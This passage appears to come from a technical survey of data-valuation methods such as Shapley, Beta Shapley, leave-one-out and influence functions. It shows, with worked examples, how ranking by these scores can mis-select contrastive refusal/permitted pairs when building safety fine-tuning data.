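| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The example $a_1$ can add value to a subset only if the subset contains no other copy of $a$. The Banzhaf value gives most of its weight to subsets containing about half the data, and with ten copies, such a subset is very unlikely to exclude the other nine. The Shapley value gives more weight to small subsets, which more often exclude them.

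Redundancy among pairs lowers these scores, but having many pairs doesn't by itself make them redundant. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, analysed a market in which some traders hold a right glove and others a left glove. A matched pair sells for a dollar and unmatched gloves are worthless. With equal numbers of left and right gloves, each glove has a value of 50 cents however many there are, because each additional pair earns another dollar. A hundred contrastive pairs would resemble this market if each taught a model about a different part of the line between refusing and answering, whereas a hundred paraphrases of one pair would resemble Example B.

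Shapley also worked out the values for unequal numbers of gloves. With one right glove and eight left gloves, the right glove is worth 89 cents and each left glove 1.4 cents. Suppose a safety dataset has one permitted question and eight interchangeable refusals, any one of which would complete a pair worth 10 points. The permitted question gets 8.9 points and each refusal gets 0.14. This is a reasonable way to assign credit, since the permitted question is the scarce half of the pair. But if $c$ and $d$ are also available and only three examples can be kept, top-k selection keeps the permitted question, $c$ and $d$, and drops all eight refusals. That selection is worth 9 points, and replacing $d$ with any of the refusals would raise it to 16.

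### Example C: each half does harm alone

Adding only one half of a pair can lower utility. After training on refusals alone, López-Ávila and colleagues' model refused most of XSTest's harmless prompts, which would lower its score on a test that gave enough weight to over-refusal. In the third example, each half alone lowers utility by 4, but the two together raise it by 10. Each single dividend is therefore $-4$, and the pair's dividend is 18.

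The Shapley value is still 5 for each half, because $-4 + 18/2 = 5$. Leave-one-out gives 14. But take a semivalue that puts a weight of 0.8 on the empty set and 0.2 on the set containing the partner. Each half now scores

$$0.8 \times (-4) + 0.2 \times 14 = -0.4$$

Both halves look harmful, although adding the two of them is worth 10 points.

Those weights are one setting of Beta Shapley. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) proposed it as a generalisation of Data Shapley with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. To compute the value of example $i$, we can draw a number $q$ between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution with mean $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, include each of the other examples with probability $q$, and measure what $i$ adds. Averaging over many draws gives the Beta Shapley value. The partner is present with an average probability of $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, so each half receives that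 share of the pair's dividend.

| Setting $(\alpha, \beta)$ | Share of a pair's dividend | Each half in Example A | Each half in Example C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the same as Shapley | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| (4, 1) | 20% | 2 | −0.4 |
| (16, 1) | 6% | 0.6 | −2.9 |

These shares don't depend on the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples, the (4, 1) setting puts only 0.4% of its weight on the empty set, but each half in Example C still scores $-0.4$ if the other examples don't interact with the pair, because subsets without its partner carry 80% of the weight.

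Kwon and Zou favoured small subsets because one more example makes little difference to a model trained on a large dataset, so noise tends to hide its contribution. Their experiments supported this choice. They flipped 10% of the labels in 15 classification datasets and used each score to find the errors. The average F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged examples that were errors, was 0.46 for the (16, 1) setting, 0.41 for Shapley and 0.18 for leave-one-out. They also trained classifiers on a quarter of each dataset, sampling examples in proportion to their scores. The average accuracy was 75.7% with either the (4, 1) or the (16, 1) setting, 74.9% with Shapley, 72.2% with uniform random sampling and 56.4% with leave-one-out.

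These datasets had no deliberately constructed pairs, so the results don't show how the settings would perform on contrastive data. The results do explain why people use these settings. Tamine and colleagues, for example, chose (4, 1) because it had done best in an earlier benchmark.

The sampling rule in Kwon and Zou's test never uses an example with a negative score, so it would be particularly bad for Example C. It would exclude both members of the pair and lose the 10 points. A lopsided version of the example is probably closer to safety data. In this version, the refused member alone does harm ($-4$), the permitted member alone changes nothing (0), and the pair is still worth 10. The (4, 1) setting gives the refused member $-1.2$ and the permitted member 2.8, so a developer who discarded negative scores would keep only the permitted member. The Shapley values are 3 and 7, so the same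 developer would keep both.

Beta Shapley can change how examples rank, because it reduces what an example gets from pairs without reducing what the example gets for itself. In Example A, moving from Shapley to the (4, 1) setting lowers the score of each half of the pair from 5 to 2, which puts it below $d$ at 3. Kwon and Zou justify leaving the Shapley framework partly by arguing that the scores needn't add up to the total utility, since multiplying every score by the same constant changes the sum but not the ranking, and only the ranking matters for selection. This is true, but it doesn't cover the change in Example A, where the scores aren't all multiplied by the same constant.

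Even so, discounting pairs can make sense when there is room for very few examples, because an example's partner is then unlikely to be selected. Tian and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tried different semivalues in their selection method and found that settings such as (4, 1) could have an advantage when selecting very little data.

### When the scores undervalue a pair

Per-example scores don't always undervalue contrastive pairs. Suppose the test measures what a pair teaches, and the pair has value only when both examples are present. If neither example has a substitute in the data, leave-one-out gives each one the pair's full value, while Shapley and Banzhaf give each one half of it. An example's score falls below half only if the data contains substitutes or the score puts most of its weight on small subsets.

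Selection can also fail when the scores are reasonable, because the cut-off can keep one half of a pair and drop the other. In Example A, this happened when two examples were selected but not when three were. How much this can hurt selection depends on how the pairs are arranged in the ranking.

In a dataset of separate pairs and single examples, with positive dividends and no copies, a subset's utility is at most the sum of its Shapley values. The two are equal unless the subset contains only half of a pair. Top-k selection maximises that sum, so the selection is the best possible if the cutoff doesn't split a pair. If the cutoff splits one pair, the loss is at most the score of the half that was selected. In Example A that limit was 5 points, and the actual loss was 4.

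In an ideal ranking, the two halves of each pair sit next to each other, so cutting the list would lose very little value in a large dataset. But ties and noise can scatter them. Suppose there are 100 pairs, each worth 10, and only 100 of the 200 examples can be kept. The best choice is 50 complete pairs, worth 500. All 200 examples have the same Shapley value, so a selection that breaks ties at random would contain about 25 complete pairs on average, worth about 249, which is half the attainable value even though every score is exact.

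Noise in estimated scores can also put the two halves of a pair at opposite ends of a ranking, even if their true scores are equal. Wang and Jia valued images from the CIFAR-10 dataset five times, changing only the random seed used in training. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.04 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the rankings were almost unrelated.

Changing the weights can't fix every case. Fried shows that an example's score under any semivalue depends only on the total of its dividends from groups of each size, not on which partners those dividends came from. Take four examples $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$, each worth nothing alone. Let $p$ with $q$ and $r$ with $s$ have dividends of $+10$, and let $p$ with $r$ and $q$ with $s$ have dividends of $-10$. Each example belongs to one good pair and one bad pair, so every semivalue gives all four a score of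 zero. Yet keeping only $p$ and $q$ gains 10 points, while keeping only $p$ and $r$ loses 10.

Real datasets are unlikely to look exactly like this. Fried proves, for instance, that if every semivalue gives every example a score of zero, a utility function that isn't constant must sometimes fall when an example is added. But the same pattern can be part of a more ordinary utility function, where it would change which subset is best without changing any score. Finding it would require measuring interactions between examples directly.

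### Why an equal split can still be fair

An equal split is easier to defend as a way of paying people. Suppose two contributors each supply half of the pair in Example A. Neither half has any value without the other, so nothing in the data justifies paying one contributor more. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) formalizes this argument. If a group creates a value of 1 together and nothing otherwise, three of Shapley's conditions determine the payments. Outsiders get nothing and the interchangeable members share the whole amount equally, so each member of a group of $t$ gets $1/t$. Because scores add up when utilities do, the same rule applies to every dividend in the dataset.

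Whether scores add up to the total value matters much more for paying contributors than for ranking examples. Under leave-one-out, a buyer in Example A would pay 29 for data worth 19. Under the first-addition score, the buyer would pay 9 and the pair's contributors would get nothing.

Under the Shapley value, submitting the same data twice can lower a contributor's payment. In Shapley's glove market, if one trader has a right glove and another has a left glove, each gets 50 cents. With two right gloves and one left glove, each right glove is worth about 17 cents, or 33 cents for the two. Likewise, if the contributor of $a$ in Example A submitted a second copy, their payment would drop from 5 to 3.33, and the owner of $b$ would get 6.67. But copying can raise a contributor's payment when the data already contain substitutes. With three right gloves and one left glove, each right glove is worth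 8.3 cents. If one of the three traders with right gloves brings a second, the value of each right glove falls to 5 cents, but that trader now gets 10 cents for the two.

Stability is another standard of fairness. A division of the proceeds is stable if no group of contributors could earn more by leaving and selling their data as a separate set. Economists call the set of stable divisions the core. The Shapley value is in the core whenever a game has increasing returns throughout, as Example A does. But stability alone doesn't require an equal split. Giving $a$ all 10 points and $b$ none would also be stable, because $b$ can't earn anything by leaving. The condition that interchangeable contributors get equal shares rules this out, but that condition is open to dispute if the contributors differ in ways the utility function doesn't capture. Dehez describes weighted Shapley values, which divide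 each dividend according to weights set from outside the game. If writing the permitted member took three times as much work as writing the refusal, weights of three to one would give the permitted member 7.5 of the 10 points and the refusal 2.5.

No division of Example B's value is stable. The first $a$ and $b$ could earn 10 on their own, and so could the second pair, but all four together still earn only 10. The Shapley value gives each pair 5, so either pair would do better by selling separately. The equal-treatment argument for paying 2.5 per half still holds, because the four contributors are interchangeable in value. But a score of 2.5 means only that each contributor deserves a quarter of the proceeds, not that a training set could do without all four halves. Top-k selection nevertheless drops all four if higher-scoring examples fill the available places.

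Dividing the value of a pair also requires evidence about what each half does without the other. In *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, Behnam (2026) studies this problem for AI agents that retrieve stored memories to answer questions. If two memories always appear together in an agent's records, the records can determine at most their combined value, because raising one memory's value and lowering the other's by the same amount fits the outcomes equally well. Behnam's method merges such memories and scores them as one. The same limit would apply to contrastive pairs if a developer always added or removed both halves together. Splitting the pair's measured total equally would then rest on an assumption about fairness.

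## When does ranking by score provably pick the wrong set?

Examples A to C show that ranking by score can pick a poor training set even when every score is exact. Several recent theorems go further and show how bad the result can get and what causes it. Most of them come with a result about when ranking by score works, and those conditions are a good guide to whether it is safe to rank contrastive pairs this way.

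### Different utilities, same scores

A dataset of $n$ examples has $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets, each with its own utility, and the Shapley value reduces these utilities to $n$ scores. With 20 examples, it reduces 1,048,575 utilities to 20 scores. Many different utility functions must therefore have the same scores.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three clients who supply training data. The test data come equally from three sources, A, B and C. In one scenario, each client holds data from a different source, so any one client gives a utility of 1/3, any two give 2/3, and all three give 1. In another, clients 1 and 2 both hold the data from A and B, and client 3 holds the data from C. Clients 1 and 2 each give 2/3 alone, and still 2/3 together. Client 3 gives 1/3 alone, and 1 with either of the others.

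Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both scenarios. In the second, client 3 always adds 1/3, while whichever of clients 1 and 2 comes first adds 2/3 and the other adds 0. If only two clients can be chosen, every pair is equally good in the first scenario. In the second, clients 1 and 2 have a combined value of 2/3, while clients 1 and 3 have a combined value of 1. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which scenario they are in.

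Wang and colleagues prove that ranking by Shapley value can pick the wrong set whatever the scores are. For any list of scores and any two different subsets, neither of them empty or the full dataset, some utility function with exactly those Shapley values makes the first subset at least as good as the second, and another makes it worse. The proof uses games that change utilities without changing scores. For a group $T$ of two or more examples, one such game assigns 1 to any subset containing exactly one member of $T$ and 0 to any other subset. The members of $T$ are interchangeable and the full dataset has utility 0, so every Shapley value in this game is zero. Adding or subtracting a large enough multiple of a suitable game reverses the comparison between the two subsets.

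If $T$ is a contrastive pair, the game is a reward or penalty for having only half of it. Examples A and C differ only by such a penalty. Each half alone is worth 0 in Example A and $-4$ in Example C, but its Shapley value is 5 in both. Adding a reward of 5 for having only one half to Example A would turn the pair into two independent examples worth 5 each, and their Shapley values would still be 5. So Shapley values can't distinguish a contrastive pair from two unrelated examples that are each useful alone.

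Wang and colleagues also state the result in terms of guessing. Suppose a developer applies a test to the Shapley values to decide which of two subsets is better. The test's total is its chance of being right when the first subset is at least as good plus its chance of being right when the second is better, each for the worst possible utility function. A coin flip scores 1/2 on each, for a total of 1, and no test can exceed that. This standard is very demanding, since one misleading utility function in each direction is enough to give the usual rule, which prefers the subset with the larger sum of scores, a total of 0.

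The proof extends to leave-one-out, Banzhaf and any other semivalue whose weights are consistent across dataset sizes. Weights are consistent if, when the dataset grows by one example, the old weight on a subset equals the new weight on that subset plus the new weight on the subset with the added example. Beta Shapley with fixed parameters also meets this condition, so changing the weights doesn't avoid the problem.

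### When the scores are enough

Tian and colleagues reply that real utility functions come from particular datasets and learning algorithms, so a worst case over all conceivable functions may never arise. Wang and colleagues themselves identify two situations in which ranking by Shapley value is optimal.

Ranking by Shapley value can pick the best set when the data mixes clean and bad examples, such as correctly labelled and mislabelled ones. Suppose that replacing any bad example with any clean one never lowers utility, whatever else is in the training set. Then every clean example has a Shapley value at least as high as every bad one. If there are $k$ clean examples, they are also the best set of size $k$, because replacing the bad examples in any other set of that size with the missing clean ones never lowers its utility.

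Their experiments with logistic regression fit this account. When they flipped a large share of the labels, selection by Shapley value matched or beat the best of 50,000 random subsets. When they flipped none, it did about as well as an average random subset and much worse than the best. This helps explain why Shapley values are good at finding label errors but unreliable for choosing among good examples.

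Contrastive pairs can break the replacement condition. In Example C, a correctly labelled refusal lowers utility by 4 if its counterpart is missing, so replacing a mislabelled but harmless example with that refusal would make the model worse. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees the best set at only one size. If there isn't room for all the clean examples, a developer can't use the theorem to decide which to keep.

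The other situation is a utility function of the form

$$U(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big)$$

where each example has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ is increasing. Wang and colleagues call this a monotonically transformed modular function, and for it the top $k$ examples by Shapley value are the best choice at every $k$. One case is whether a kernel classifier gets a single test input right. Each training example votes for or against the correct answer, with a strength that depends on its similarity to the test input, and $f$ checks whether the total is at least zero.

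Because $f$ can jump, this form allows some complementarity. A single contrastive pair fits if each half has weight 1 and $f$ jumps when the total reaches 2, but two separate pairs don't fit. Let $a$ and $b$ be one pair and $c$ and $d$ another, each pair worth 10 together and nothing when split. The set $\{a, b\}$ is better than $\{a, c\}$, so $b$ must have a larger weight than $c$. But $\{c, d\}$ is better than $\{b, d\}$, so $c$ must have a larger weight than $b$. The form requires one ranking of the examples to hold in every context, but with several pairs the best next example depends on which halves are already in the set.

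Real utility functions may still come close to this form. Wang and colleagues fitted a function of this form to the utilities of sampled subsets, using 200 versions of each dataset with different amounts of label noise. Shapley selection tended to work better when the fit was better. A poor fit was much less informative, because results then varied widely. Even a good fit is probably weak evidence that pairs don't matter, because a few important pairs would account for very little of the variation in utility across random subsets.

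### Copies

Ranking by score can also pick the wrong set when added examples bring diminishing returns. Patel, Karimireddy and colleagues prove this in *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026) with a nearest-neighbour learner, which gives each input the response of the closest training example. Suppose the test inputs sit at several separate locations, each with its own correct response. The learner gets a location right only if the training data include an example from it, and further examples from there add nothing. Utility is the total weight of the locations covered, so returns diminish throughout.

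Now suppose there is room for 10 examples. One location has a weight of 1, ten others have a weight of 0.99, and each location has 10 identical examples. An example adds its location's weight only if it comes before the other nine in a random ordering, so its Shapley value is a tenth of that weight. Ranking by score therefore picks all 10 examples from the location with a weight of 1. Together they are worth 1, while one example from each of ten locations would be worth up to 9.91. Top-k selection can fall to about $1/k$ of the best utility, so it doesn't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best utility as $k$ grows.

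Leave-one-out does even worse. If every example has a copy, every score is zero, so selecting by score is a random draw. Patel and colleagues add many locations of very low weight so that it mostly lands on those. For $k = 10$, their construction has 101,010 examples, and a random ten are worth about 0.2 on average, compared with 10 for the best ten.

Drawing examples at random in proportion to their Shapley values, rather than taking the top $k$, doesn't solve the problem. Patel and colleagues construct datasets where this sampling achieves at most $3/k$ of the best utility on average, even if the developer recalculates the values after every draw. The low-weight locations are so numerous that they hold most of the total value, so most of the draws go to them.

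These datasets are designed to make the scores fail. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, work out the loss in a more neutral case, with $r$ groups of near-copies that are all the same size and equally valuable. Every example has the same Shapley value, so top-k selection is again a random draw. If the groups are large, it covers an average of

$$r\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{r}\right)^k\right)$$

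groups. With ten groups and room for ten examples, that is about 6.5 groups, where one example from each would cover all ten. The loss is 35%, not 90%, and it shrinks as $k$ grows well beyond $r$. Unequal groups can even help. With nine unique examples and one group of 91 copies, all ten groups being equally valuable, the Shapley value ranks the unique examples first, and the top nine are a best possible nine.

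Bai and Zhi found a similar loss on real images. They chose ten CIFAR-10 images by KNN-Shapley, which gives exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and trained a simple classifier on features from a pre-trained vision model. The ten highest-scoring images covered 5.3 of the 10 classes on average and gave 43% accuracy. Ten random images covered 6.3 classes and gave 54%. Taking the highest-scoring image from each class gave 68%, so the scores were useful within a class but misleading across classes. Ten images is a tiny training set, though, and in Bai and Zhi's simulations the gap had disappeared once there was room for three examples per class. Balancing by label would also do less for safety data, where just two labels, refuse and answer, cover many separate boundaries between what to refuse and what to answer.

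A limit on redundancy restores some guarantees. With the utility of the empty set at zero, the curvature of a utility function with diminishing returns is

$$\kappa = 1 - \min_i \frac{U(N) - U(N \setminus \{i\})}{U(\{i\})}$$

The fraction compares what an example adds to all the other data with what it adds alone. If every example keeps at least half of its stand-alone contribution, $\kappa$ is at most 0.5. Patel and colleagues prove that the top $k$ examples by leave-one-out score achieve at least $1 - e^{-(1-\kappa)}$ of the best utility, and the top $k$ by Shapley value achieve at least $1 - e^{-(1-\kappa)^2}$. At $\kappa = 0.5$, these bounds are 39% and 22%.

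Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, reach a similar conclusion by treating selection as a series of choices. Ranking by a semivalue amounts to approximating the utility function by a sum of fixed scores and repeatedly picking the example with the highest remaining score. This approximation gets worse as curvature rises. Tian and colleagues summarise their guarantee for the Shapley value as $(1-\kappa)^2$ of the best utility, or 25% at $\kappa = 0.5$.

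A single exact copy makes $\kappa = 1$, which reduces all three guarantees to zero. The guarantees also assume diminishing returns, so they don't apply to a dataset with even one complementary pair.

### Boundaries

Patel and colleagues show that increasing returns arise in one of the simplest learning problems there is. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct response changes at 1/2. If the training data have examples on both sides, the learner puts its threshold midway between the closest example on the left, $L$, and the closest on the right, $R$. If all the examples are on one side, it gives that side's response everywhere. For test inputs spread evenly over the interval, accuracy is 1/2 with one side missing and

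$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|L + R - 1|$$

with both sides present.

Training on only an example at 0.4, or only one at 0.6, gives 50% accuracy, the same as no training data. Training on both puts the threshold at 0.5 and gives 100%. The idealised table for the Python pair has the same numbers, but here they follow from how the learner works.

Patel and colleagues measure how far a utility function departs from diminishing returns by its submodularity defect, the largest amount by which an example's gain on a set can exceed its gain on a subset of that set. They put the defect of the threshold learner at 1/4, but their accuracy formula gives 1/2, because the example at 0.6 adds 0 to the empty set and 50 points to the set containing 0.4. The difference is close to 1/4 in some cases where the smaller set already contains an example on the same side of the true threshold. For example, if the data contain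 only an example at 1, adding one at 0.51 changes nothing. But if there is also an example at 0.49, the threshold starts at 0.745, and adding 0.51 moves it to 0.5 and raises accuracy by 24.5 points, from 75.5% to 100%.

A score based on what each example does alone fails when returns increase in this way, but a developer who chooses examples one at a time may still pick the right set. In the threshold problem, the first choice is a guess, but after that it is easy to see which example on the other side of the threshold helps most.

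Patel and colleagues construct a harder problem in which choosing examples step by step also fails. The data come in $k$ groups, and the developer can select $k$ examples. Each group has a probability of $1/r_0$ of being good, which means it adds utility once the selection includes $r_0$ of its examples. The other groups never add utility within that limit. The developer can't tell whether a group is good until they have selected $r_0$ examples from it. With 1,000 groups, room for 1,000 examples and $r_0 = 10$, the developer can test 100 groups and will find about 10 good ones. Someone who knew which groups were good could complete nearly 100. In general, no selection policy can achieve more than $4/r_0$ of the best utility in expectation, and since $r_0$ can grow with $k$, no policy can guarantee a constant fraction of the best utility.

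This theorem places no restriction on contrastive pairs, because its bound for groups that need only two examples is $4/2$. It also assumes that every example used in a test counts against the budget. That assumption fits a developer who pays for each new label, but someone who already has the data could run one trial per group, with ten examples from each, and find all the good groups before selecting anything.

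Another theorem concerns methods that fix all their trial runs in advance. Patel and colleagues note that such a method can express any set it chooses as a list of scores, by giving the chosen examples high scores and the rest negative ones. Scores can therefore always encode a good set, and the difficulty is finding one. They describe a utility function with $k$ layers, each containing one correct example and many wrong ones. Utility is the number of consecutive layers, starting from the first, that the selection gets exactly right. Choosing examples one at a time gets every layer right. A method that plans the same number of trials in advance gets no more than 6 right on average, however large $k$ is, because a trial gives information about a layer only if its selection gets all the earlier layers right. Contrastive pairs don't obviously form such long chains.

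### Does a large dataset solve the problem?

Increasing returns are largest when there is little data. If the threshold learner already has examples on both sides of 1/2, a new example can only move the existing threshold. Patel and colleagues prove that the defect is then at most $R - L$, the width of the gap around 1/2. If the existing data, which they call the core, consist of $m$ random examples, the expected defect is at most $4/m$. Both bounds still hold after the correction from 1/4 to 1/2. With 100 random examples, the expected defect is at most 4 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 50 when starting with no data.

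They looked for the same trend in two real problems: logistic regression on a9a, a standard classification dataset, and a small neural network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST. From a random pool of examples, they repeatedly drew a set, a smaller set inside it, and one further example, and measured how much more the example added to the larger set than to the smaller one. In both problems, the largest violation fell as the pool grew. However, they drew both sets from the pool, and the smaller one could contain a single example, so the experiment doesn't directly test adding examples to a fixed core. Random draws would also tend to miss rare cases where an example is useful only with one particular partner.

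A small defect is also less reassuring when a developer adds many examples, because the guarantees for selection weaken by an amount proportional to $k$ times the defect. If the defect is about $4/m$, the guarantees remain useful only when the developer adds far fewer examples than the core already contains, and they don't help with choosing the core itself.

*When do Score-based Data Valuation Methods Work and Why?* (NCSA, 2026), the abstract of a talk by Patel, extends the result about cores to uniformly stable learning algorithms, whose predictions barely change when one training example changes. But with such an algorithm no single example can add much in any context, so the defect has to be small, though many small interactions could still add up.

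*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect interactions to fade in large datasets. It considers what happens to one data source's Shapley value as more and more other sources, drawn at random from a common population, join it. If utility depends smoothly on the average features of the pooled data, the value approaches a formula based on the source's size and on how it differs from the population in ways that affect utility, and no other individual source appears in that formula. But a counterpart written to match one particular refusal isn't a random draw, and if adding it sharply changes the model's answer, the smoothness assumption may not hold.

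A large refusal dataset probably doesn't count as a core if it has no examples near a particular line, because the threshold learner's bound depends on the width of the gap, not the number of examples. Let higher numbers stand for more harmful requests, with 1/2 as the line between answering and refusing. Suppose a developer has 10,000 examples, but the most harmful permitted request is at 0.3 and the least harmful refused one is at 0.9.

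| Examples added near the line | Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 90% |
| Permitted request at 0.49 | 0.695 | 80.5% |
| Refused request at 0.51 | 0.405 | 90.5% |
| Both | 0.5 | 100% |

Adding the permitted request lowers accuracy by 9.5 points if the refused one is absent and raises it by 9.5 points if the refused one is already in the dataset. That is a difference of 19 points in a dataset of 10,000 examples. If those examples had been a random sample, the expected difference would have been at most 0.04 points.

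Refusal datasets are rarely random samples of real requests, since developers tend to collect clearly harmful ones. Real requests also involve many boundaries between harmful and harmless, and a dataset can have examples on both sides of one boundary but none near another. López-Ávila and colleagues' political pairs look like an example of this. After training on a mixture with thousands of refusals and general harmless examples, Qwen3-8B still refused about half of the harmless requests in the pairs until the team added counterparts.

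Patel and colleagues recommend removing near-duplicates, making sure the data cover the relevant regions, and only then selecting by score. For contrastive data, removing near-duplicates could reduce that coverage. They suggest clustering similar examples and keeping a representative of each cluster, but the two halves of a contrastive pair have nearly identical inputs. Unless the clustering also considers the responses, both halves may land in the same cluster, and one of them would be discarded.

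## Why do gradient-based scores miss what a pair does?

The theorems above assume that a developer knows the exact score of every example. Computing leave-one-out or Shapley values for a large language model takes too many training runs, so people usually estimate an example's effect from its gradient. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the example's loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way.

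Gradients add up, which makes them convenient for scoring groups of examples. But the two gradients of a contrastive pair can largely cancel, and then neither alone gives a good idea of what the pair teaches.

### From one gradient to a group's score

Suppose training finds the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \ell_j(\theta)$. Now give example $i$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The gradient is zero at the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$, so

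$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

Write $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$'s loss and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes the curvature of the training loss. Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + g_i = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g_i$$

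Let $f$ be the quantity of interest, such as the average log-probability of the correct responses in a target set. By the chain rule, the influence of example $i$ on $f$ is

$$I(i) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

A positive score means that giving the example slightly more weight would raise $f$. Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-I(i)/n$.

For a group $S$, we give every member the same extra weight. The derivation is identical except that the sum of the members' gradients replaces $g_i$, and therefore

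$$I(S) = \sum_{i \in S} I(i)$$

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation and is absent from real retraining.

Gradient-similarity methods are similar to influence functions but simpler. TracIn, from 2020, leaves out the curvature and takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient at several points during training, then adds up the results. LESS, a method for choosing instruction-tuning data, compares only the directions of the two gradients, after adjusting for the optimiser. Both methods score each candidate without regard to which other candidates are selected.

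Ignoring the length of a gradient can change the ranking of examples a lot. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) estimated how one training step on each of 200 examples would change a simple linear model of Llama 3.2's refusals. Half the examples were refusals of harmful requests and half were answers to ordinary ones. Dividing each score by the length of the gradient produced scores that correlated at −0.80 with the originals and reversed the expected order of the two halves, so they kept the original scores.

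### Two gradients that cancel

Suppose a logistic regression decides whether to refuse a request, and each request has two features. The first is the wording that both members of a pair share, such as "how do I kill", and the second is the detail that separates them. The refused member is $(1, 0.1)$ with label 1, and the permitted member is $(1, -0.1)$ with label 0. The model's probability of refusing is $p = 1/(1+e^{-w \cdot x})$, and the gradient of the loss is $(p - y)\,x$, where $y$ is the label.

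With both weights at zero, $p = 0.5$ for every request. The refused member's gradient is $(-0.5, -0.05)$ and the permitted member's is $(0.5, -0.05)$. Their sum is $(0, -0.1)$. The table shows the result of one training step of size 1.

| Trained on | Weights after the step | Probability of refusing the harmful request | Probability of refusing the harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused member | (0.5, 0.05) | 62.4% | 62.1% |
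| Permitted member | (−0.5, 0.05) | 37.9% | 37.6% |
| Both | (0, 0.1) | 50.2% | 49.8% |

Training on either member alone mostly changes the weight on the shared wording, so the model then treats both requests almost identically. When the model trains on both members, the changes to that weight cancel and only the weight on the distinguishing detail grows. The gap between the two requests is still tiny after one step, but further training on the pair widens it without changing the weight on the shared wording.

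If the model refuses whenever $p$ is above 50%, it gets one of the two requests right after training on one member of the pair and both right after training on both, as in the idealised table for the Python pair. The weight changes add up exactly, but accuracy doesn't, because it depends on which side of 50% $p$ falls for each request.

### A correct total can still give a bad ranking

Before safety training, a model tends to answer everything. We can represent that by starting the weights at $(-0.5, 0)$, which gives both requests a 38% chance of refusal. Suppose the target set contains one harmful and one harmless request of the same form as the pair. The simplest gradient score is the dot product of a training example's gradient and the target set's average gradient, which is TracIn with a single checkpoint.

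| Starting model | Refused member | Permitted member | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards answering (−0.5, 0) | 0.079 | −0.044 | 0.035 |
| No lean (0, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Leans towards refusing (0.5, 0) | −0.044 | 0.079 | 0.035 |

In every row, the pair's total score correctly gives the rate at which a small step on both members reduces the average test loss. But if the model starts out answering everything, the refused member gets a high score and the permitted member gets a negative one. In a dataset of many such pairs, top-k selection with room for half the examples would keep every refused member and no permitted ones, so the model would train only on refusals and learn to over-refuse.

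The refused member's high score isn't a mistake either, because the model needs to refuse more and a small step on the refusal is the quickest way to reduce the loss. But continued training on refusals alone pushes the first weight past zero, and the model then refuses the harmless request too. Someone who scores the data once, before training, and then trains on the top examples for hundreds of steps is using a prediction about the first small step to choose data for all the later ones.

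Including the curvature helps in this example. The training loss curves 100 times less along the distinguishing detail than along the shared wording, so multiplying by $H^{-1}$ magnifies the detail. With curvature computed from the pair itself, the scores of the refused and permitted members in the first row become 1.65 and 0.61, both positive. (These figures are only illustrative, since the derivation assumes a model that has already reached the minimum of its training loss.)

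This advantage is easily lost. People usually add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature to make the matrix invertible. Adding 0.01 is enough to make the permitted member's score negative again. Damping matters most in directions with little curvature, and the detail that separates a contrastive pair likely lies in one of them.

### What the sum leaves out

Even a perfect ranking by influence would leave out how training on one example changes the effect of another. Start again from zero weights and take the step on the refused member. The model now refuses the permitted request with probability 62%, so the permitted member has more to correct, and its gradient is 24% longer than before. A second copy of the refused member would have less to teach, and its gradient is 25% shorter. The influence score uses gradients from one fixed model, so it misses both changes. (Heo and colleagues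 prove a general version for logistic regression, in which similar inputs are complementary if their labels differ and redundant if they agree.)

How much this matters in practice depends on the groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) compared the sum of the members' influences with the result of retraining without the group. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including spam, hospital records and handwritten digits. From each dataset they picked 1,700 groups of training examples, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data. They chose most groups to be coherent, such as clusters of similar inputs or examples with large influence on the same test point.

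The summed influence scores ranked the groups by actual effect very well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they usually underestimated the size of the effect, sometimes by a lot. This is the best evidence for adding up influence scores, and it surprised Koh and colleagues, who had tried to make the approximation fail. They also constructed artificial data on which the summed influence had the wrong sign, so the good results must depend on something about real datasets.

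The correlation is less reassuring for contrastive pairs. The largest groups were 100 times the size of the smallest, and bigger groups tend to have bigger predicted and actual effects, which probably accounts for some of the correlation. A method can also rank whole groups correctly while ranking the members of each group badly, as the two-feature example shows, and top-k selection uses only the ranking of individual examples.

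Basu, You and Feizi (2019) later tried to correct the sum by adding second-order terms in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. For linear models, this brought the estimates closer to the true effects of removing groups of examples. According to Heo and colleagues, it works less well for non-linear models.

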